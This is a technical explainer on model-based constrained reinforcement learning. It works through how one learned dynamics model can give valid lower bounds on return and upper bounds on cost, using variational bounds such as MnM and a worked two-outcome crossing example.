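# Bounding return from below and cost from above with one learned model

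## Why one model can fail to bound both return and cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the expected sum of rewards over time, discounted so later rewards count for less.

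Reward alone is a poor guide for an agent that can do damage. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) gives the example of a driverless car that earns money for each completed trip and incurs a big fine for a traffic violation or a collision. A designer could subtract the fines from the earnings, but a car that earns enough could then afford to crash. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids this by keeping the hazard in a separate signal, the cost, and giving it a budget:

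$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected discounted sum of costs, and $d$ is the budget, the largest $J_c(\pi)$ that the designer permits. The budget limits an average, so a policy that meets it can still have an episode with high cost. The best policy may also have to randomise, for example by taking a risky route only some of the time.

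### Planning inside a learned model

A model-based agent does not know the dynamics of its environment (the probability of each next state given a state and an action), so it estimates them. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop, in which the agent acts, records the transitions, updates its model on them, uses the model to improve its policy, and acts again. Most such agents train the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the dynamics that make the recorded transitions most probable. Learning a model is appealing because an agent that can practice on thousands of simulated trips needs fewer real trips, and fewer real accidents, to learn.

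The agent searches for the policy with the highest return in the model, so an error that inflates a policy's return makes the agent more likely to choose that policy. According to *RENEW* (2026), the central vulnerability of the approach is that the policy finds transitions the model misestimates and collects returns from them that do not transfer to the real environment. This is usually called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that rank in one order in the model and in the opposite order in the real environment. Over the set of all policies that may change with time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. A model can still be exploitable when the set is restricted to finitely many policies.

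The same model errors affect predicted cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can meet the budget in the learned model but exceed it in reality, because the predicted cost does not account for the model's error. The budget makes this worse because, among policies with equally high predicted returns, the search favors those whose cost the model understates over those whose cost it overstates.

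### The multiplier

Many algorithms handle the budget by folding it into the objective. They form the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and let the policy maximise it while a second rule adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation. When cost exceeds the budget the price rises, and when the policy is safely under the budget the price can fall. In its simplest form the rule adds to $\lambda$, after each round, a small multiple of $J_c(\pi) - d$, and stops at zero.

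This mechanism is delicate even with accurate costs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout training, because the multiplier responds to the accumulated excess cost and so lags behind the policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much the results depend on the value of $\lambda$. A learned model adds a different problem, because if $J_c$ comes from the model, the multiplier responds to the model's estimate of the cost. If that estimate is 0.4 against a budget of 0.5, the multiplier falls whatever the real cost is, and damping can't correct the error.

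### The two guarantees

Because the model will be wrong somewhere, a cautious designer wants a guaranteed lower bound on the real return of any policy the agent proposes, and a guaranteed upper bound on its real cost. The policy is safe if the cost bound is within the budget, and worth running if the return bound is high.

A bound is valid if the inequality holds and tight if it is close to the true value. Validity alone is easy to achieve. If cost can never exceed 1, then 1 is a valid upper bound on the cost of every policy, but using that bound rules out every policy when the budget is less than 1.

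Respectable theorems can end up nearly as uninformative. The simulation lemma, which Wei and colleagues quote in a recent form, limits the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. For the policy that gathered the data, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the model's average error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a very small error, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The formula then allows a gap of about 140 times $R_{\max}$. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no return can exceed 100 times $R_{\max}$ in the first place.

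A cost bound can also be too loose to be practical. Ma and colleagues found their own theoretically correct bound so conservative that the planning problem might have no solution. Simply adding a constant to the cost estimate is not an adequate substitute for a proper bound. In the experiments of *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), agents broke the constraint more often when the constant was 5 than when it was 3.

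### A crossing with two kinds of hazard

A small example shows how one guarantee can hold while the other fails. An agent can attempt a crossing or stay where it is. An attempt succeeds with probability $p$, giving a return of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Staying put has zero return and zero cost. From its data, the agent knows only that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The true value is 0.7, so the true expected return of an attempt is 7. The cost budget is 0.5.

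The problem has two versions. In version A, the hazard lies on the way to the goal, so every success costs 1 and every failure costs 0. The real cost of crossing is then 0.7, which is over budget. In version B, failure leads to the hazard, so every failure costs 1 and every success costs 0. The real cost is then 0.3, which is within budget.

Each value of $p$ in the interval is a candidate model. The model with $p = 0.4$ is pessimistic for return, and the model with $p = 0.8$ is optimistic.

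| Version | Model | Predicted return (true: 7) | Valid lower bound on return? | Predicted cost | True cost | Valid upper bound on cost? | Verdict on crossing (budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: success costs 1 | p = 0.4 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | 0.7 | no | passes, but is unsafe |
| A: success costs 1 | p = 0.8 | 8 | no | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes | rejected, rightly |
| B: failure costs 1 | p = 0.4 | 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | rejected, but is safe |
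| B: failure costs 1 | p = 0.8 | 8 | no | 0.2 | 0.3 | no | passes, and is safe |

The top row is dangerous because a designer who chose $p = 0.4$ to avoid overstating the return has also understated the cost. In version A the cost is always one tenth of the return, so lowering the predicted return also lowers the predicted cost. A single model that bounded both would need $10p \le 7$ and $p \ge 0.7$, and only the true model satisfies both. In version B the cost is 1 minus a tenth of the return, so any $p$ of 0.7 or less gives two valid bounds.

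The verdict in the bottom row is right by luck. If the true probability had been 0.45, the true cost of crossing would have been 0.55, but the model with $p = 0.8$ would still have predicted 0.2. In the third row, 0.6 is a valid but loose bound on a cost of 0.3, so the agent forgoes a crossing that it could safely have made.

None of this requires model exploitation in the sense defined above. Every model in the interval correctly ranks crossing above staying put for return. The verdict is still wrong because a budget is a threshold on an absolute number, and a model can rank all the policies correctly while placing them all on the wrong side of that threshold.

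The direction of the cost error depends on both the model's bias and how reward and hazard are related in the environment, which the designer may not know. Version A resembles tasks in which going faster earns more reward but also breaks the rules. In the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm with no constraint reached a return of about 4,260 at a cost of 894 with one simulated four-legged robot, while its Lagrangian variant reached 2,423 at a cost of zero. These figures compare policies, not models, but they make it plausible that a model which underestimated the robot's speed would underestimate both return and cost. Version B resembles tasks in which an accident ends the job. The driverless car can face both situations at once, because a collision loses it the fare, while jumping a red light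 may get it there sooner.

### A correction term or a worst-case model

There are two ways to turn a fallible model into a bound. One is to add a correction term to the reward or the cost, large enough to cover whatever the model gets wrong. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, explain why it has to cover the dynamics. Suppose the agent has a valid upper bound on the cost of every single step and adds these up along simulated episodes. The total can still fall short of the real cost, because the model may lead the agent into costly states less often than reality does. The repair starts from an inequality that is always true:

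$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi) + \bigl|\,J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)\,\bigr|.$$

If the agent can find a per-step penalty that adds up in the model to at least the gap on the right-hand side, then the predicted cost plus the total penalty is a valid upper bound. Yu and colleagues prove this for any model consistent with the data. They also note that too large a penalty keeps the agent from reaching high rewards.

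The same device works for return with the sign reversed. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) derive an error margin that applies to both return and cost, in either direction. Under their theory, a new policy is guaranteed to be safe if the known cost of the current safe policy, plus the predicted change, plus the margin, stays within the limit. The margin includes maxima over all states, which can't be computed in practice, so their algorithm uses averages instead and offers only approximate safety. For return alone, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, prove a lower bound that holds for any dynamics model, even a deliberately optimistic one, provided the reward includes the right correction.

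In the crossing example, the middle of the interval, $p = 0.6$, is off by at most 0.2. Correcting for this error gives a return lower bound of $6 - 2 = 4$ and a cost upper bound of $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ in version A and $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ in version B. All three bounds are valid, and the agent did not need to know how the hazard relates to the reward. A model with $p = 0.4$ may be off by as much as 0.4, so its bounds are 0 for return, 0.8 for cost in A and 1 for cost in B. These are also valid, but the return bound and the cost bound in B are worthless. With correction terms, the choice of model affects only how tight the bounds are, so one model can bound both quantities as long as each has its own correction.

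The other way is to choose a model that errs in the wanted direction. The designer defines an uncertainty set, which contains the models considered possible given the data, and evaluates the policy in the worst of them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) defines a cost upper bound of this kind as the highest cost over all plausible dynamics. This bound needs no correction because the real dynamics are in the set, so the real cost cannot exceed the highest cost. However, a model chosen as the worst for one quantity is guaranteed to bound only that quantity. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) therefore defines separate worst cases for return and cost. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) evaluates both in a single model, either the worst for return or the worst for cost. The top row of the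 table shows a case where the worst model for return fails to bound cost.

The two methods can be combined in one algorithm. Searching all plausible dynamics for the worst case is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues use one central model and add an uncertainty penalty to its cost. They prove that the penalised cost is never below the worst case, so it is still a valid upper bound, though it may be looser. Both methods also assume that the interval estimated from the data contains the true probability. If the true probability of crossing were 0.9, outside the interval, a cost bound of 0.8 in version A would be false under either method.

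### Which way return should err

It is always safer to overestimate cost than to underestimate it, because an overestimate wastes opportunities while an underestimate lets harm through. For return, the more useful bound depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to deploy a finished policy wants a lower bound, but an agent that is still learning often does better with an upper bound, because optimism leads it to explore where it can learn something. Wendl and colleagues note that poor performance during learning is tolerable, but safety has to hold in every episode. Their agent therefore plans optimistically and hands control to a known cautious policy whenever the pessimistic cost estimate reaches the budget. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) similarly requires safety under all plausible dynamics but plans optimistically under one of them. *Optimistic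 Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes its optimistic and pessimistic estimates with separate models. One exception is the exploratory policy in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a lower bound on cost. This may help exploration but cannot certify that a policy is safe.

Optimism about return goes wrong when the agent can choose whichever model suits it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) examines the standard optimistic method, which chooses the pair of policy and plausible model with the best objective among those that meet the budget. In version A of the crossing, an agent that can only cross or stay put would choose $p = 0.5$, the most rewarding model under which crossing is within budget. It would predict a return of 5 and a cost of exactly 0.5, but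 incur a cost of 0.7. *DOPE* keeps the optimistic model and adds a separate pessimistic penalty to the cost.

Switching from a guarantee to exploration also reverses which version of the crossing is harder. A guarantee requires a return estimate no higher than the true return and a cost estimate no lower than the true cost. In version B, $p = 0.4$ satisfies both conditions, but in version A only the true value, $p = 0.7$, does. Exploration requires both estimates to be at least as high as the true values. In version A, $p = 0.8$ satisfies both conditions. Version B requires $10p \ge 7$ and $1 - p \ge 0.3$, which only $p = 0.7$ satisfies, and the agent does not have that value.

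## A model trained jointly with the policy, and what its return bound says about cost

Most model-based agents train the model to predict recorded transitions and the policy to earn a high return. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch, and Wei and colleagues survey evidence that a more accurate model often fails to produce a better policy. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that the field still repeats this mismatch when it judges learned models mainly by the quality of the images and video they generate.

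Mismatched No More (MnM), by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains both the model and the policy to raise the corrected lower bound on return mentioned earlier. If the same correction worked for cost, one model could bound both return and cost.

### Deriving the return bound

Write $p$ for the real dynamics, $q$ for the model and $\tau$ for a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. $R(\tau)$ is the discounted return of that trajectory, and it has to be positive. The agent wants the average of $R(\tau)$ under $p$, but the trajectories it can generate cheaply come from $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(\tau)$ gives

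$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

This identity is the basis of importance sampling. It holds for both return and cost, with any model that gives some probability to every trajectory that can occur. Wei and colleagues describe a method that uses it directly, but $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is a product with one ratio per step, so on long trajectories a few very large weights can dominate the average.

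MnM takes logarithms instead. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log R(\tau) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\bigr].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the bound in this trajectory-level form. The bound replaces the product of ratios with a sum, which is easier to estimate, but it gives an inequality instead of an equality.

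An agent that learns step by step needs a reward for each step. Eysenbach and colleagues obtain one by treating the episode as if it stopped at a random time, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of stopping at step $t$. The discounted return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected reward at the stopping time. They apply Jensen's inequality twice, to the average over stopping times and to the average over trajectories. The policy's own probabilities cancel, since the same policy acts in both worlds, and the result is

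$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Bigr],$$

$$\tilde r_t = (1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{p_t}{q_t} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of the transition at step $t$ under the real dynamics and under the model. The policy is trained in the model to maximise the sum of the augmented rewards $\tilde r_t$. The correction term $\log(p_t/q_t)$ is negative whenever a transition is more likely under the model than under the real dynamics. Its average over the model's transitions is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the real dynamics, so that average is never positive. The bound still holds when the model is inaccurate, though it is looser. Earlier lower bounds either held only for policies and models close to the current ones or applied only to problems small enough to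 list every state.

Eysenbach and colleagues omit the factor $1-\gamma$ on $\log r_t$ from the formula their algorithm uses, and Wei and colleagues omit it from their version of the bound. The shorter formula is still a lower bound when no reward exceeds 1, although a looser one, but it can fail when rewards are larger. With a constant reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the logarithm of the return is 6.9, while the shorter formula gives 230 even for a perfect model.

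### The classifier

Because $p$ is unknown, the agent estimates the correction by training a classifier to tell real transitions from model transitions that begin with the same state and action. Let $C$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to "real". For the best possible classifier, $C/(1-C)$ equals $p/q$, so the logarithm of these odds is the correction.

This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them. Here the model learns to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real and that also lead to high-value states.

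Eysenbach and colleagues state that the theorem holds only if the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no classifier could do better even if it knew the true probabilities. The bound is therefore valid for any model, provided the ratio is correct. The method needs an accurate classifier instead of an accurate model, and training pushes the model to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The correction also has a practical drawback, because it penalises the policy for visiting places where the model is wrong, which are often the places worth exploring. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the correction hurt performance on continuous robot-control tasks, so for those tasks they kept the new training objective for the model but let the policy maximise the ordinary reward. This variant, MnM-approx, performed about as well as a standard model-based method on three locomotion tasks and better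 on a set of robot-hand tasks with complicated contacts. These results support the model's training objective but do not test the bound, which is not guaranteed for a policy trained on uncorrected rewards.

### The best model is optimistic about return

Since the model is free to be anything, training picks whichever model makes the bound highest. At the level of whole trajectories this is

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)]},$$

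and the gap between the two sides of the inequality is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. The best model makes each trajectory more likely in proportion to its return, so it is optimistic. Without the correction it would overstate the return, but with the correction it makes the bound exact.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove this for a more complicated variant of their bound, in which the discount is also learned. They have no algorithm for that variant, and its best model may have to predict the next state from the entire history. The simpler step-by-step bound can be loose even when the world is fully predictable and the model is perfect. If the reward alternates between 1 and 10 and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the average reward is 5.5, but the bound uses the geometric mean, which is about 3.2.

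The learned model was optimistic in experiments. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally, the model's noise pushed it towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one that practised with the true dynamics. When the model had to treat the cells in each block of nine alike, which blurred the obstacles, the corrected agent still reached the goal, while an agent without the correction tried to walk through a wall. Exact calculation in the grid world confirmed that the objective stayed below the logarithm of the true return.

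In a simulation of a running robot, the learned model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping. That may help the robot learn to run, but the model would undercount falls if someone also used it to measure them. Version B of the crossing has the same problem because failure is the hazard. The return-optimal model, calculated below, puts the probability of success at 0.9625 when it is really 0.7. Its uncorrected prediction of the cost is therefore 0.0375, an eighth of the real 0.3. If the true success probability were 0.45, the return-optimal model would put it at 0.9 and predict a cost of 0.1, and the agent would approve a crossing that is over budget.

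Importance sampling would correct the predicted cost exactly by counting each simulated failure eight times. But this model is built to estimate return well, and it produces so few failures that the estimate has eleven times the variance it would have under the true dynamics.

### Applying the bound to cost

Replacing reward with cost in the return bound gives a valid lower bound on cost, but checking a budget requires an upper bound. In version A, with a model whose success probability is 0.54, the bound guarantees only that the cost is at least 0.37. This calculation adds 1 to the cost so that its logarithm exists, then subtracts the 1 at the end. A designer who compared 0.37 with the budget of 0.5 would approve a crossing whose real cost is 0.7.

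Training the model and policy jointly to reduce a lower bound on cost would make the problem worse, because the model can lower the bound without limit by diverging further from reality. With a lower bound on return, joint training raises the bound and so makes it tighter.

The repair is to bound from below something that rises as cost falls. Eysenbach and colleagues do not treat cost, so what follows is a new derivation from their theorem and not a published result. Let $C(\tau)$ now be the cost of a trajectory, $M$ its largest possible value and $k$ a positive constant. The complement $M + k - C(\tau)$ is always positive, so the inequality applies to it. Rearranging gives

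$$\mathbb{E}_p[C(\tau)] \le M + k - \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log(M+k-C(\tau)) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

This is an upper bound on cost for any $q$, and it uses the same ratio $p/q$ as the return bound. One model and one Bayes-optimal classifier therefore give valid bounds on both return and cost. The choice of model affects only how tight the bounds are.

### Three models for version A

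The crossing has a single step, so the trajectory-level bound applies directly. A failed attempt has zero return, and zero has no logarithm, so we add 1 to every return and subtract it at the end. With the same constant added, the complement of cost is 2 minus the cost.

A successful crossing then has a shifted return of 11, and a failure has 1. Multiplying these by their true probabilities gives weights of $0.7 \times 11 = 7.7$ and $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$, so the return-optimal model has success probability $7.7/8 = 0.9625$. In version A the complement is 1 after a success and 2 after a failure. The weights are $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ and $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the cost-optimal model has success probability $0.7/1.3 = 0.538$.

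The average logarithm of the complement under the return-optimal model is 0.026. Subtracting 0.229, the model's divergence from the true dynamics, and exponentiating gives 0.82, so the cost bound is $2 - 0.82 = 1.18$. The last two columns repeat the calculations for the same three models with a constant of 10 instead of 1.

| Model (success probability) | Return lower bound, constant 1 (true: 7) | Cost upper bound, constant 1 (true: 0.7) | Return lower bound, constant 10 | Cost upper bound, constant 10 |
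|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-optimal (0.9625) | 7.00 | 1.18 | 5.51 | 3.01 |
| True dynamics (0.7) | 4.36 | 0.77 | 6.25 | 0.71 |
| Cost-optimal (0.538) | 2.43 | 0.70 | 3.71 | 1.13 |

Every entry is a valid bound. With a constant of 1, the model whose return bound is exact has a useless cost bound, since no crossing can cost more than 1. For the model whose cost bound is exact, the lower bound on return is barely a third of the true value. The true dynamics give the second-best bound on both return and cost, because Jensen's inequality loosens the bounds even when the model is perfect.

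The model that gives the tightest upper bound on cost underestimates the cost. It predicts 0.538, while the real cost is 0.7, and the correction raises the prediction to exactly 0.70.

The conflict comes from the environment. One model makes both bounds exact only if the shifted return is proportional to the complement of cost on every trajectory. In version A, no choice of constants achieves this, because success has the higher return and the lower complement. In version B, adding 10 to the return gives 20 for success and 10 for failure, and keeping 2 minus the cost as the complement gives 2 and 1, so the two are proportional. A model with success probability 0.82 then gives a return bound of exactly 7 and a cost bound of exactly 0.3. Even the return-optimal model from the table gives a cost bound of 0.45 in version B, which is within budget.

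### Choosing the constant

A larger constant reduces the loss from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is nearly straight over a range that is small compared with its distance from zero. Under the true dynamics, moving from 1 to 10 improves the return bound from 4.36 to 6.25 and the cost bound from 0.77 to 0.71. But it also magnifies the penalty for a wrong model, and the cost bound under the model with success probability 0.9625 goes from 1.18 to 3.01. Write $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. As $k$ grows, the bounds approach

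$$e^{-D}\,\mathbb{E}_q[R] - (1-e^{-D})\,k \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-D}\,\mathbb{E}_q[C] + (1-e^{-D})(M+k).$$

If the model is perfect, $D$ is zero and both bounds equal the model's own predictions. Otherwise, the penalty grows with $k$ until both bounds are useless.

In long tasks the second effect dominates. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, each step costs either 0 or 1, and the model predicts a discounted cost of 5 out of a possible 100. Applied to each step, the complement construction gives

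$$J_c(\pi) \le \frac{c_{\max}+k}{1-\gamma} - \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde c_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $\tilde c_t$ is the augmented reward with $c_{\max}+k-c_t$ in place of $r_t$. If the model is perfect, the bound is 6.8 with a constant of 1 and 5.2 with a constant of 10. Now let the model diverge from reality by 0.001 at each step, roughly the effect of using a probability of 0.68 where the truth is 0.70. The bounds become 25 and 109. A constant of 10 is the better choice for a perfect model, yet an error this small makes its bound larger than the highest possible cost.

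### When the ratio comes from data

All these numbers use the true ratio $p/q$. A classifier that cannot distinguish the return-optimal model from reality would assign a probability of one half to every transition, and the correction would be zero. With a constant of 1, the claimed lower bound on return would be 9.05, but the true value is 7. In version B, the claimed upper bound on cost would be 0.05, but the true value is 0.3. Both guarantees fail because they depend on the same classifier.

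The agent in the crossing knows only that the success probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. It can make the bounds safe by using the largest correction that any value in this interval gives. For a model with success probability 0.6, the largest correction occurs at 0.8, and the constant-1 bounds are 2.80 for return and 0.81 for cost in version A, or 0.63 for cost in version B. For the same model, the plain additive correction gave 4, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, so the logarithmic form is no tighter here. Its advantages are that it supplies an objective for training the model and that a classifier can estimate it in large problems, though the classifier's estimate doesn't include this worst-case allowance.

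### Two other upper bounds on cost

Cost also has direct upper bounds that do not go through the complement. Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, derive an upper bound for a different purpose, estimating how probable a statistical model makes the observed data. Carried over to cost, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C(\tau)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\frac{p(\tau)\,C(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

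The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the inequality holds for any $q$ that gives some probability to every costly trajectory. The best model here makes costly trajectories more likely, the opposite of what the complement bound favours. In version A, costly trajectories are also the rewarding ones, and the return-optimal model gives a cost bound of 0.71. In version B, the return-optimal model almost never produces the costly failures, and its cost bound is 1.55.

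With the return-optimal model, a designer could compute both upper bounds on cost and keep the smaller, which is still valid. It is 0.71 in version A and 0.45 in version B. The same model gives the return exactly. So in a one-step problem with a known ratio, one optimistic model can bound return and cost well enough for the designer to reach the right verdict in either version.

The bound gets looser on longer tasks because the squared ratio multiplies from step to step, so small errors compound. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 where the true probability is 0.7, independently at each of 100 steps, the bound on a trajectory whose cost is always 1 is 7.7. After 200 steps it is 59.

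Dieng and colleagues warn that an estimate of the logarithm of such a bound from a finite sample is biased and may not be an upper bound. They therefore optimise the bound without the logarithm, which gives an unbiased estimate, but a finite sample can still miss rare events. In version B, twenty simulated crossings under the return-optimal model contain no failure 47 per cent of the time, and the estimated cost bound is then zero.

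Another upper bound uses an exponential. For any $\eta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C] \le \frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{\eta C}\bigr] = \max_q\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q[C] - \frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, it gives 0.79 in version A and 0.42 in version B, both good bounds. The expression on the right computes it with a model, but is an upper bound only at the maximum. In version A, a model with success probability 0.538 gives $0.538 - 0.058 = 0.48$, which is below both the real cost and the budget. In version B, the return-optimal model gives a negative number. Stopping the optimisation early only loosens the complement bound, but here it can make an unsafe policy look safe.

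The maximising model is pessimistic about cost. In version B its success probability is 0.46, while the return bound is tightest when that probability is 0.96, so the exponential bound in effect needs a separate model.

### The same exponential applied to reward

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) trained a model and a policy on one variational objective before MnM did. In its method, VMBPO, the likelihood that an episode counts as a success is proportional to the exponential of its return. VMBPO alternates between finding the model and policy that best explain success and moving a baseline policy towards them. The paper shows that the best model multiplies the real probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value.

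At its maximum over models, this objective is the exponential expression above with return in place of cost, so it is an upper bound on return. Eysenbach and colleagues expand it for small $\eta$ as

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{\eta R}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_p[R] + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p[R] + \dots$$

A policy that maximises this objective seeks risk, because variance raises the objective. In the crossing with $\eta = 1$, the objective is 9.64 against a true return of 7, and under the model the agent fails about twice in 100,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on this family of methods, explains that an agent allowed to alter the dynamics, even with a penalty, will remove the unlikely disasters that make risky actions bad. The tutorial's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed during inference.

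Eysenbach and colleagues compared MnM with VMBPO on a small problem in which one state gave slightly more reward but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and collected less reward than MnM, which avoided it. They chose differently because MnM takes a trajectory's probability of success to be proportional to its return, while VMBPO uses the exponential of the return.

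For cost, the exponential has the opposite effect on behaviour, because an agent that minimises average cost plus a multiple of its variance avoids risk. The exponential also bounds cost from above, as safety requires, but the same property makes it misleading about return. An agent that used the exponential for cost and the logarithm for return would need one model to be pessimistic about cost and optimistic about return. These requirements roughly agree in version A, where the success probabilities are 0.86 and 0.96, but conflict in version B.

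### What the multiplier does to the bound

The logarithm in MnM requires a positive argument. To apply MnM directly to the Lagrangian reward, $r - \lambda c$, instead of bounding cost separately, the designer has to add a constant larger than $\lambda c_{\max} - r_{\min}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward. This constant has to rise with the multiplier $\lambda$.

In version B, we choose the constant so that the worst outcome counts as 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the real value of return minus weighted cost is 6.7, and a perfect model gives a bound of 3.7. With $\lambda = 20$, the real value is 1.0 and the bound is −9.9. The gap grows from 3.0 to 10.9 even though the model and the policy stay the same. If the model has errors, the larger constant also increases the penalty for them.

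The best model also changes with $\lambda$, the weight on cost. In version A, its success probability is 0.96 when $\lambda = 0$, 0.7 when $\lambda = 10$ and 0.175 when $\lambda = 20$, so the model has a new target each time $\lambda$ changes. Even a tight bound on the combination of return and cost would not show that the cost alone is within budget.

Keeping two bounds avoids the growing constant. Let $B_R$ be the lower bound on return and $B_C$ the complement-based upper bound on cost, both computed from the same model. Then

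$$B_R - \lambda\,(B_C - d) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$, and the constants inside the two bounds can stay fixed. Model and policy can both raise the left-hand side. Each bound is the exponential of an expected sum, so it can't be optimised as a single ordinary reward, but each gradient step is equivalent to one on a weighted mixture of the two augmented rewards, with weights that the agent updates as it learns.

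The multiplier $\lambda$ still determines which bound the model is optimized for. In version A with constants of 1, the model is return-optimal when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 10$, the best shared model has a success probability of about 0.78, and its bounds are 5.4 for return and 0.85 for cost. As $\lambda$ grows further, the model approaches the cost-optimal one and the return bound falls towards 2.4, even though the policy is the same. Training a separate model for each bound would prevent this, but the two bounds would no longer share one model.

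### The nearest published methods

No published method appears to train a dynamics model and a policy together on one variational objective with a cost constraint. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) comes closest in form. It also derives a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and it requires the variational distribution to meet the cost budget. But that distribution varies only the actions and keeps the real dynamics, which therefore cancel from the bound, and the method learns reward and cost values from recorded experience. Keeping the real dynamics avoids VMBPO's risk-seeking but does not address how model error affects cost. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to budgets that change after training and also keeps the real dynamics.

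*FOSP* (2024) does learn a model that predicts cost. The model's training objective is also a variational lower bound, but on the probability of the recorded data. A high value therefore means that the model fits the data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about return or cost.

The closest published method to the exponential cost bound, *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), uses no dynamics model. It learns a policy from a fixed dataset and estimates the policy's cost by reweighting the recorded transitions. An adversary then shifts the weights to make the estimated cost as high as possible, within a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *COptiDICE* converts this maximisation into minimising the logarithm of an average exponential. This is safer because an unfinished minimisation overestimates the adversary's result, whereas an unfinished maximisation would underestimate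 it. The guarantee still depends on accurate reweighting and on a divergence limit wide enough to cover the sampling error.

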